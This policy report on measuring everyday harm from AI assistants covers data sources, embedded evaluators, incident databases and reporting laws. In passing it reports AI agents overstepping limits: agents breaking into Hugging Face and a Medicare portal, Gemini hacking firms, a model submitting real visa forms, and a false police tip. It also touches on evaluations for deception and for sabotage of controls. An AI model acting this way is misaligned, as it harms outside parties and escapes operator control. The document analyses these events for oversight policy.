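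The selection step also made more mistakes than its headline score suggests. The researchers checked 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70% were about AI harm, so roughly 170,000 of the 575,000 may not have been. They report a recall of 97%, which means that only one of the 50 rejected posts was about AI harm. But in the full collection, the model rejected about nine posts for each one it accepted. If 2% of those rejections were mistakes, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was closer to 80%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single misjudged post. The roughly 400,000 relevant posts are plenty for discovering new kinds of harm, but the totals are not a reliable count of posts about AI harm.

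Representative surveys are much better at measuring how common something is. A random sample includes people who use several assistants, or none, and people who would never post on Reddit. If 5% of 5,000 adults say an assistant's advice cost them money, the true share is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of that. Pop-up questions inside a product are a poor substitute because, as one NIST participant warned, most people ignore them and the unhappy ones reply.

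Surveys, like classifiers, are unreliable for rare harms because false positives can outnumber real cases. If a harm has affected one adult in 10,000, a survey of 5,000 will most likely include nobody who suffered it. But if one respondent in 200 ticks the wrong box, about 25 people will wrongly report it. Surveys also miss harms that people don't know about, such as when a manager's chatbot ranks a job applicant 40th and the applicant never finds out.

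Donated chat logs show how a harm developed, because users can hand over months of conversations and tell researchers what happened next. Users can also donate logs from several products, which no provider could combine. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest and chatbots' claims to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages might keep people talking, or they might appear once people have talked for a long time.

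Many of the study's 19 participants came from a support group, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users have such experiences. Because it starts with people who were harmed, it also doesn't measure how many others had similar conversations and were fine. Donated logs also contain private information about people who haven't consented to sharing it, such as a partner the user often discussed.

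To learn whether use and harm go together, researchers need to measure both in the same people. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang and colleagues, 2025). They followed nearly 1,000 people for 28 days, recording their use and surveying them about their wellbeing. The heaviest users reported more signs of emotional dependence. The researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of use, such as voice or text, but not to different amounts, so the finding doesn't show that heavy use caused the dependence. People who were already becoming dependent may have used ChatGPT more.

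Researchers could replace the questionnaires with health records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. Suppose 100,000 users allowed researchers to link their use to hospital admissions, and 150 of the 50,000 heavier users were admitted for a mental health crisis in a year, compared with 100 of the lighter users. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but it could arise because lonely or ill people turn to assistants more often. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying model updates that reach everyone within two days, and checking whether admissions then rose among the provider's users but not among other people. They would need a great many users and an update that caused harm quickly.

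Court records provide the fullest account of individual cases. A lawsuit can force a provider to produce the conversation, and the court also hears what happened to the person, as in the Tumbler Ridge cases. But these records exist only when somebody knows enough to sue, and most people with a small loss never sue.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Both had promised this in September, soon after the Hugging Face break-in, and Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". These evaluators could in principle look at records that no other outsider sees.

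Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Syzov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look "under the hood" with employee-level access* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

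OpenAI's programme, which it described a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is more restricted. It involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce has six weeks, from early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on any request for further access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

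Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

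This dispute is about how deeply the evaluators can look, but what they look for matters more for everyday harm, and most of them are studying the models. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task), reading transcripts from training and test runs rather than from the public's conversations. At Anthropic, the consulting firm Accenture will test models and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

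Policy researchers have encouraged this focus. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. These priorities are a reasonable response to agents that broke into another company, but an evaluator could cover all three without learning whether the assistant gives patients wrong doses.

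Some everyday harm may still be visible. A model that manipulates people in tests may well manipulate users, and OpenAI's stated scope includes safeguards and monitoring systems, possibly including those that detect users in distress. Anthropic's earlier pilot with three research groups is probably the closest outsiders have come to studying ordinary use, but the groups worked only from summaries.

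An evaluator with every permission an employee has would still face the five blind spots, because the company's own staff face them too. For example, an evaluator at Anthropic can't see a user's chats with ChatGPT or what happened to the 300 job applicants. Such access helps most when a company has the evidence but outsiders doubt that it is looking properly, as with OpenAI's decision about the flagged account in June 2025.

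### The case for limiting access

Providers have good reasons not to open their records to everyone. Users didn't expect strangers to read what they typed. But many questions about harm can be answered with counts, without sharing the conversations themselves. An outside researcher could write the instructions for a classifier, and the provider could run it on its own computers and release only the totals. To check the classifier, researchers could read conversations from users who had agreed to it. This approach works less well for harms that nobody has identified yet.

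Companies can also invoke privacy when nobody affected has asked them to, as OpenAI did over the Tumbler Ridge logs.

Anthropic's two further reasons are that some of its information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Trade secrets have already limited what the public can learn. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from that assessment, which is much broader than the categories it announced in October.

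The assessment was about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, so it inevitably involved secrets. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from the share of medical answers that contain a wrong dose. Figures on use by industry or region are more sensitive, because rivals could use them to find customers. Stein and colleagues concede this, but add that more openness might be good for competition.

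Providers could instead give such figures to a government in confidence. Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer its surveys. However, Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments promised companies full confidentiality. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing them early helps attackers. A delay is harder to justify when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because users could protect themselves if they knew.

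## What do incident reports capture, and who has to file them?

Outside evaluators can examine only what a company has recorded, whereas an incident report can come from anyone who saw the harm and can cover what happened after the conversation ended. But several people have to handle a report before anyone learns from it. A witness notices the event and describes it to someone, who checks the description, merges it with other reports of the same event and decides whether to investigate. Investigators look for the cause, the provider fixes it, and other companies hear about it so they can check their own systems.

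Incident reporting works well for bird strikes on aircraft, because pilots usually know when they have hit a bird and they know whom to tell. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

When a general assistant contributes to harm, often nobody knows enough to file a report. For example, a rejected job applicant may not know that a model was involved, and the model's provider may never learn of the rejection.

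Even people who know what went wrong seldom tell the government. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. Suppose an assistant's advice harmed 1,000 users. If a fifth of them blamed the advice, and a tenth of those told an agency, the agency would receive 20 reports. More of them would probably tell the provider, but Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always record what the harm was.

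### Two databases built from public reports

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database, which a non-governmental project runs. Anyone can submit an event, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to include it. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. The editors don't have to establish that the system caused the harm, and rarely could.

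The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, doesn't depend on submissions. Its software searches the web for news stories about AI, groups those that seem to describe the same event, and classifies them. An event counts as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of human rights or damage to property. It counts as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm.

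Both collections have to avoid counting one event many times. The editors of the AI Incident Database attach all the articles about an event to a single entry. They can also record later cases with the same system and cause as variants of that entry. Grouping articles by event is harder for software when a story runs for months. The Tumbler Ridge shooting led to news of a banned account in February, lawsuits in April and September, and a ruling on chat logs in December. A program might record some of the later stories as new events, although an editor would recognise them all as part of the same one.

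For general assistants, merging reports of the same fault can hide how many people it affected. If an assistant tells 5,000 people the same wrong dose, the database may contain one entry, the same as if it had told one person. That is fine for a catalogue of the ways AI can fail, but it makes the number of entries a misleading measure of harm.

The bias towards dramatic, English-language events that Mengesha and colleagues warned about comes largely from news coverage. Journalists are more likely to cover a death with a named victim, a lawsuit and disturbing chat excerpts than a shortlist with slightly too few women on it. The OECD's monitor has also relied on English-language articles, so an assistant could give thousands of people bad legal advice in Swahili without appearing in it.

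Reports of even well-covered incidents often lack details an engineer needs, such as the model version and what the user had typed earlier. An independent database can't make a company supply them. Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to healthcare, and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

### What the law requires

The table shows the main legal duties in the EU and the United States as they stand in December 2026.

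| | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| **EU AI Act, Article 73** | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident | At most 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | No routine publication |
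| **California's SB 53** (since January 2026) | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| **New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315** (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities; in New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services | In New York, a yearly report |

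Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and social media, and to tell users and business customers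 how to report one. This could help providers of general assistants report outcomes they wouldn't otherwise hear about.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those systems. It will probably have little effect before December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning as one of the article's purposes, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns early.

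California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers four kinds of incident involving frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The first is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The second is unauthorised access to a model's parameters that leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

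California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that no reported breakout by an AI agent has clearly met the definition used in the three states.

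The California Legislature also required that the public be able to report critical safety incidents. A hospital or a bereaved parent could in principle file a report, but only about the same narrow set of events.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The duty to report illegal content covers what a model writes, whether or not it hurts anyone.

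### Four cases

A biased hiring recommendation could count as a serious incident in the EU, because discrimination can infringe laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 would apply only if the assistant were also high-risk, which depends partly on how its provider markets it. Before reporting the incident, the provider would have to learn that managers had used the assistant to rank applicants, that women had lost out, and that the assistant had probably contributed. No single conversation shows all this. The three US state laws don't cover discrimination.

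A suicide after long chatbot use is easier to notice, since families and journalists may report it. Article 55 covers deaths to which a system led indirectly, so a provider that had signed the Code would have ten days from learning of its model's involvement to report it. The dispute would be over whether the chatbot led to the death, and a provider that denies this in court has a reason not to file a report suggesting the opposite. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce that reluctance a little.

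Article 73 would probably not apply to the suicide, because the AI Act doesn't list ordinary conversation as a high-risk use. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't apply either, because it's hard to describe a chatbot as out of control when it keeps talking as its developer intended. From July 2027, a separate California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but those figures won't show which users died.

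The law works particularly badly for wrong medical answers, because the provider may have to report harm it can't see. Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 people the wrong maximum dose, 20 of them follow the advice, and two end up in hospital. In the EU, the two hospital cases could count as serious harm to health. The other 4,998 conversations would not count, because neither article requires reports of near misses. The provider could find all 5,000 answers in its records, but only the hospitals would know about the two patients.

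If an assistant recommended the wrong dose and 60 people died, California would probably still not count the harm as catastrophic, because giving mistaken advice isn't one of the model behaviors its definition covers. The US rules on medical devices would require a report only if the assistant were legally a medical device, and a general assistant usually isn't.

The fourth case is the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that this had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

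OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that it is unclear whether the company had to report the attack, since it arguably caused none of the four results in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

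The US state laws therefore clearly cover none of the four cases. This is partly intentional, because legislators wrote them to deal with catastrophes. As a result, California's yearly summaries could list no incidents in a year when assistants had harmed a great many people.

### Plans that followed the break-ins

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test. In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior Department of War official, in charge of designing a disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

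The next day, NIST and two federal security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An event doesn't count as a control incident if an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving.

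For example, Anthropic told one of its models to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. California's law would almost certainly not require a report of this, even though the episode looks much like a control incident.

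The Hugging Face break-in would also fit the federal definition. The biased shortlist, the suicide and the wrong dose would not, because in each case the assistant was answering a user and had not broken any control. Under the federal practices, the government could learn much more about rogue agents, but it would learn very little about everyday harm.

The weakness of deadlines that start only when a company discovers an incident is that they give more time to companies that monitor their models badly. In another incident Anthropic disclosed, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. California's 15 days run from discovery, so even if the law had covered the tip, most of the delay would have been legal.

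On 18 November, the California governor's office announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 published eight days earlier, argued that California needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents and to decide how officials should sort through it.

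An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The government review that followed made 18 recommendations in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.

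The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Some headlines, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), went further than the reporting recommendation did. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

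### Designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe the design of a reporting system as seven choices:

- whether its purpose is to learn from mistakes or to hold companies responsible;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it collects safety, security or rights incidents;
- whether it covers flaws and near misses or only actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- whether reporters give their names publicly, only to the recipient, or not at all;
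- whether the recipient shares the information, publishes it, audits the company or takes regulatory action.

A reporting system's purpose affects most of its other design choices. Pilots are unlikely to confess a mistake to an agency that can suspend their licences, so the FAA has NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems are rarely meant both to encourage learning and to punish, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs.

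Aviation's approach to voluntary incident reporting doesn't work everywhere. When the US railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. AI developers may behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

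*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes an incident reporting system based on those that already collect reports of harm in public health, transport and digital safety. Core AI developers would have to report severe events on a short list. Users, and companies that build products on the models, could report other problems voluntarily.

After reviewing 21 studies of US reporting systems, Gailmard and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to five features: the list of reportable events, regular updates to that list, penalties and legal protections, the mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, and access to the data. They would start with a narrow list so that early reports are consistent and don't overwhelm the agency, then expand it as needed.

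Gailmard and colleagues would send incident reports to existing agencies where possible. A fault in an AI medical device would go to the FDA, and one in an aircraft to the aviation system. This suits single-purpose systems well, but complaints about a general assistant could involve medicine, hiring and tax and go to three different agencies. None of the agencies would see that the complaints were all about the same model. Gailmard and colleagues suggest cross-referencing the reports, perhaps through a central AI office.

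A single contact point would make reporting easier for the public. The US National Response Center, for example, takes reports of events such as environmental damage and railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. In 2024, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposed giving the public an easy way to report AI incidents. It also proposed compulsory and voluntary reporting by companies, and an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases.

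GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, responds mainly to the break-ins by agents. It recommends that compulsory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators should examine the more serious cases. To make this possible, the law should specify which data developers must keep and require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did what. GovAI also wants governments to test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers should have to plan how to fix a failure, and authorities should check that they carry out the plan and share the lessons with the industry.

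Keeping data could also help with investigating everyday harm. Somebody who investigates a hospital case months later needs the conversation and the version of the model. However, a rule requiring providers to keep this data would conflict with the zero data retention that some business customers are promised, and it would keep private conversations for longer. A provider could limit the intrusion by keeping full records only of reported conversations, but it would have nothing to examine if a report came after the conversation had been deleted.

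### Should reporting be compulsory?

Voluntary disclosure has been slow. Besides OpenAI's delay in Australia, Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Some AI companies have a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities with each other, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how it worked were unclear. A legal duty to disclose removes at least some of the advantage companies gain by staying silent.

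Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some of the laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies in those states failed to report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about breaches. Data breaches are much easier to define than harm from a chatbot, so the benefits of mandatory reporting could well be smaller for AI.

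Providers can only be required to report harms they know about, and no AI law makes users or doctors report what happened after a conversation. A mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, like the one Gailmard and colleagues propose, therefore seems best, but for general assistants, most of the evidence would have to come from voluntary reports. The voluntary system would need to be much easier to use than New York City's information line, which failed to pass on most test complaints about hiring tools.

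### How much should the public learn?

Hoefer points out that reports become more sensitive as they become more useful. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Other developers could use these details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to prove that the company was at fault. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept their reports out of court. Companies that expect their documents to appear in lawsuits may also write less down.

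California's SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the California Legislature and the governor a yearly report that anonymises and combines the information. Removing names works in aviation because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so almost any useful detail could identify the company. If the office received three reports in a year, other companies would probably learn very little from a summary vague enough to conceal who sent them.

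A better compromise would let the public learn which product failed, how, and what the company has done about it, while keeping internal discussions, such as emails between engineers, confidential. A company might still lose a lawsuit because of the published facts. But people who have followed an assistant's wrong medical advice need to know it was wrong, and an anonymous summary a year later would not help them.

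### How low should the threshold be?

Requiring reports only for death or serious injury leaves out most of the evidence, including dangerous answers that a provider could correct before anyone follows them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. In a study of safety incidents in a hospital, fewer than 1% caused major harm and 82% caused none.

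But a low threshold could overwhelm whoever receives the reports. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users reported something each week, there would be 1,200 reports. At half an hour each, they would take 600 hours to read, which is a full working week for 15 people. If one user in 10,000 did, reading them would take 1,500 people. Many of the reports would be complaints about slow replies or a change in the assistant's tone.

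A vague reporting threshold is a poor solution because companies can dispute what it covers. When US rules left it unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that the defects had anything to do with safety. One later recalled cars for a defect it had said was unrelated to safety. A chatbot provider could similarly dispute what counts as "serious harm to a person's health".

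For assistants, a threshold could instead depend on how many people received the same dangerous answer. For example, a provider might have to report any medical error that could cause serious injury once it appeared in 1,000 conversations. The wrong dosage advice that 5,000 people received would meet this threshold even if nobody had yet gone to hospital, and the provider could count the cases in its own records. The threshold would not work for biased hiring, where no single answer looks wrong, or for a suicide after months of unusual conversations.

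Different recipients can also have different reporting thresholds. In several of the industries that Wei and Heim examined, local systems collect even minor incidents and pass on only those with wider lessons. A provider could similarly accept every complaint, group the ones that describe the same fault, and send the government any group that was large or serious enough. The provider would then decide which complaints the government saw, so officials would need to check a random sample of the rest.

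## How can growing harm be told from growing use?

The simplest way to use incident reports is to count them. The AI Incident Database recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* presents this as an acceleration of documented harm, and Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the figures in its yearly AI Index, also stresses the rise. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the OECD's monitor shows a similar pattern, and its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026.

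The count grew by 56% in the first year and 55% in the next. But AI use was growing quickly too. ChatGPT alone went from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, so the count could have risen even if each use had become much safer.

### What a count is made of

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = *E* × *h* × *r*

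*E* is the exposure, *h* is the harm per exposure, and *r* is the share of harms that somebody reports and a database records. The table shows invented figures for one assistant over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conversations (*E*)** | 1 million | 2 million | × 2 |
| **Harms per million conversations (*h*)** | 100 | 40 | × 0.4 |
| **Total harms** | 100 | 80 | × 0.8 |
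| **Share recorded (*r*)** | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |
| **Recorded incidents** | 10 | 20 | × 2 |

The count doubles, although the assistant has become safer per conversation and has done less harm in total.

*The Watchtower Imperative* argues that the published counts are severe underestimates. That is surely true, but an undercount distorts the trend only if the share of harms that go unrecorded changes from year to year, and that share can change abruptly. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found two matching entries for 2024, with two cases of harm between them, and 12 entries for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of the increase in cases came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal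 thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. A company that publishes an honest estimate can therefore make its product look thousands of times more dangerous than it did the year before.

The same search in the OECD's monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. News of research can also add to the count. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) is a monitor entry about a study. The monitor's software classified it as an incident because the chatbots studied had contributed to real harm.

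Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based counts can be compared with better data, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and their yearly mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Allowing for news to arrive two months late raised it to 0.20, which could still be due to chance. Over the four years with mileage data, the number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per mile appeared to fall. The researchers conclude that growth in driving explains the count, but the fall in incidents per mile could also be due to chance.

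A collision leaves a damaged car, and the company must legally report it. If news coverage tracks collisions this poorly, it probably tracks harmful conversations even less well.

### Asking a narrower question

The framework proposed by Mengesha and colleagues starts with a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" For the hiring example, it could be "Among job applicants whose CVs an employer ranks with a general assistant, how many does the assistant rank lower because of their sex, per year?" To write the question, the analyst must decide, for instance, whether to count applicants or shortlists. A question can be too narrow. One about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would match few database entries fully but many partially, such as cases involving adults. The researchers treat this as a sign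 that the analyst should revise the question.

The analyst then estimates total harm and exposure in two periods. The method depends on the evidence, which the framework sorts into four tiers:

- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, gives the figure directly.
- **Tier 2:** the analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a census. Incident databases supply a minimum for harm.
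- **Tier 3:** no figures support even a rough estimate, so experts give a plausible range.
- **Tier 4:** the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, and the analyst abstains.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the harm and exposure estimates. Declining to give a result can be useful because people easily mistake missing data for an absence of harm.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per exposure in each period. The two trends then determine the class.

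| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Escalating** | Rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| **Mitigating** | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| **Concentrating** | Falling | Rising | Protect those still exposed and find out why they fare worse |
| **Receding** | Falling | Falling | Continue what seems to be working |
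| **Unclassifiable** | Flat or unknown | Flat or unknown | Collect better data |

A harm is also unclassifiable if only one of the trends is flat or unknown.

The framework works well for self-driving cars. US regulators received 537 relevant crash reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles. Although reports nearly doubled, the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles, so the framework classifies the trend as "mitigating".

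That label is a little generous because it implies that safeguards are working. Harm per exposure can also fall because a product has attracted users who were never at much risk, and a harm in this class can still affect more people every year.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main example is conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No authoritative source has these numbers, so they built a Tier 2 estimate.

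They estimated the weekly users of all chatbots in each month from ChatGPT's weekly users and its share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the United States, which gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Added up over the weeks of each year, the exposure was about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

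The harm estimate is each month's number of conversations multiplied by a failure rate drawn from OpenAI's tests of its default models. The rate was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant conversations** | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| **Conversations with harmful replies** | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
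| **Harm per conversation** | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

On these figures, the risk per conversation fell by almost half while total harm grew by two-thirds. The researchers classed the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

The probabilities come from a simulation that repeatedly varies the four estimates at random. The researchers guessed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those guesses, exposure rises and harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the simulated results, while both rise in about 14%. The method labels only the difference between these shares, about 68%, as "mitigating" and counts the rest as unclassifiable. This is sensibly cautious, but the result depends heavily on the guesses. If the harm estimates could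 be wrong by a factor of three, "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would become the largest category at 49%.

### How far the estimate holds up

The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rate, so the two trends are not separate measurements, and dividing harm by exposure returns the failure rate. The 0.60 for 2024 is the failure rate they used, and the 0.33 for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The finding that conversations became safer means only that OpenAI's models did better on OpenAI's tests.

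Those tests use conversations chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI warned that their error rates don't represent average traffic. If the true failure rates were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 rather than 2.4 million and 4 million. The total would still rise, provided that the tests exaggerated the failure rate by the same factor in both years.

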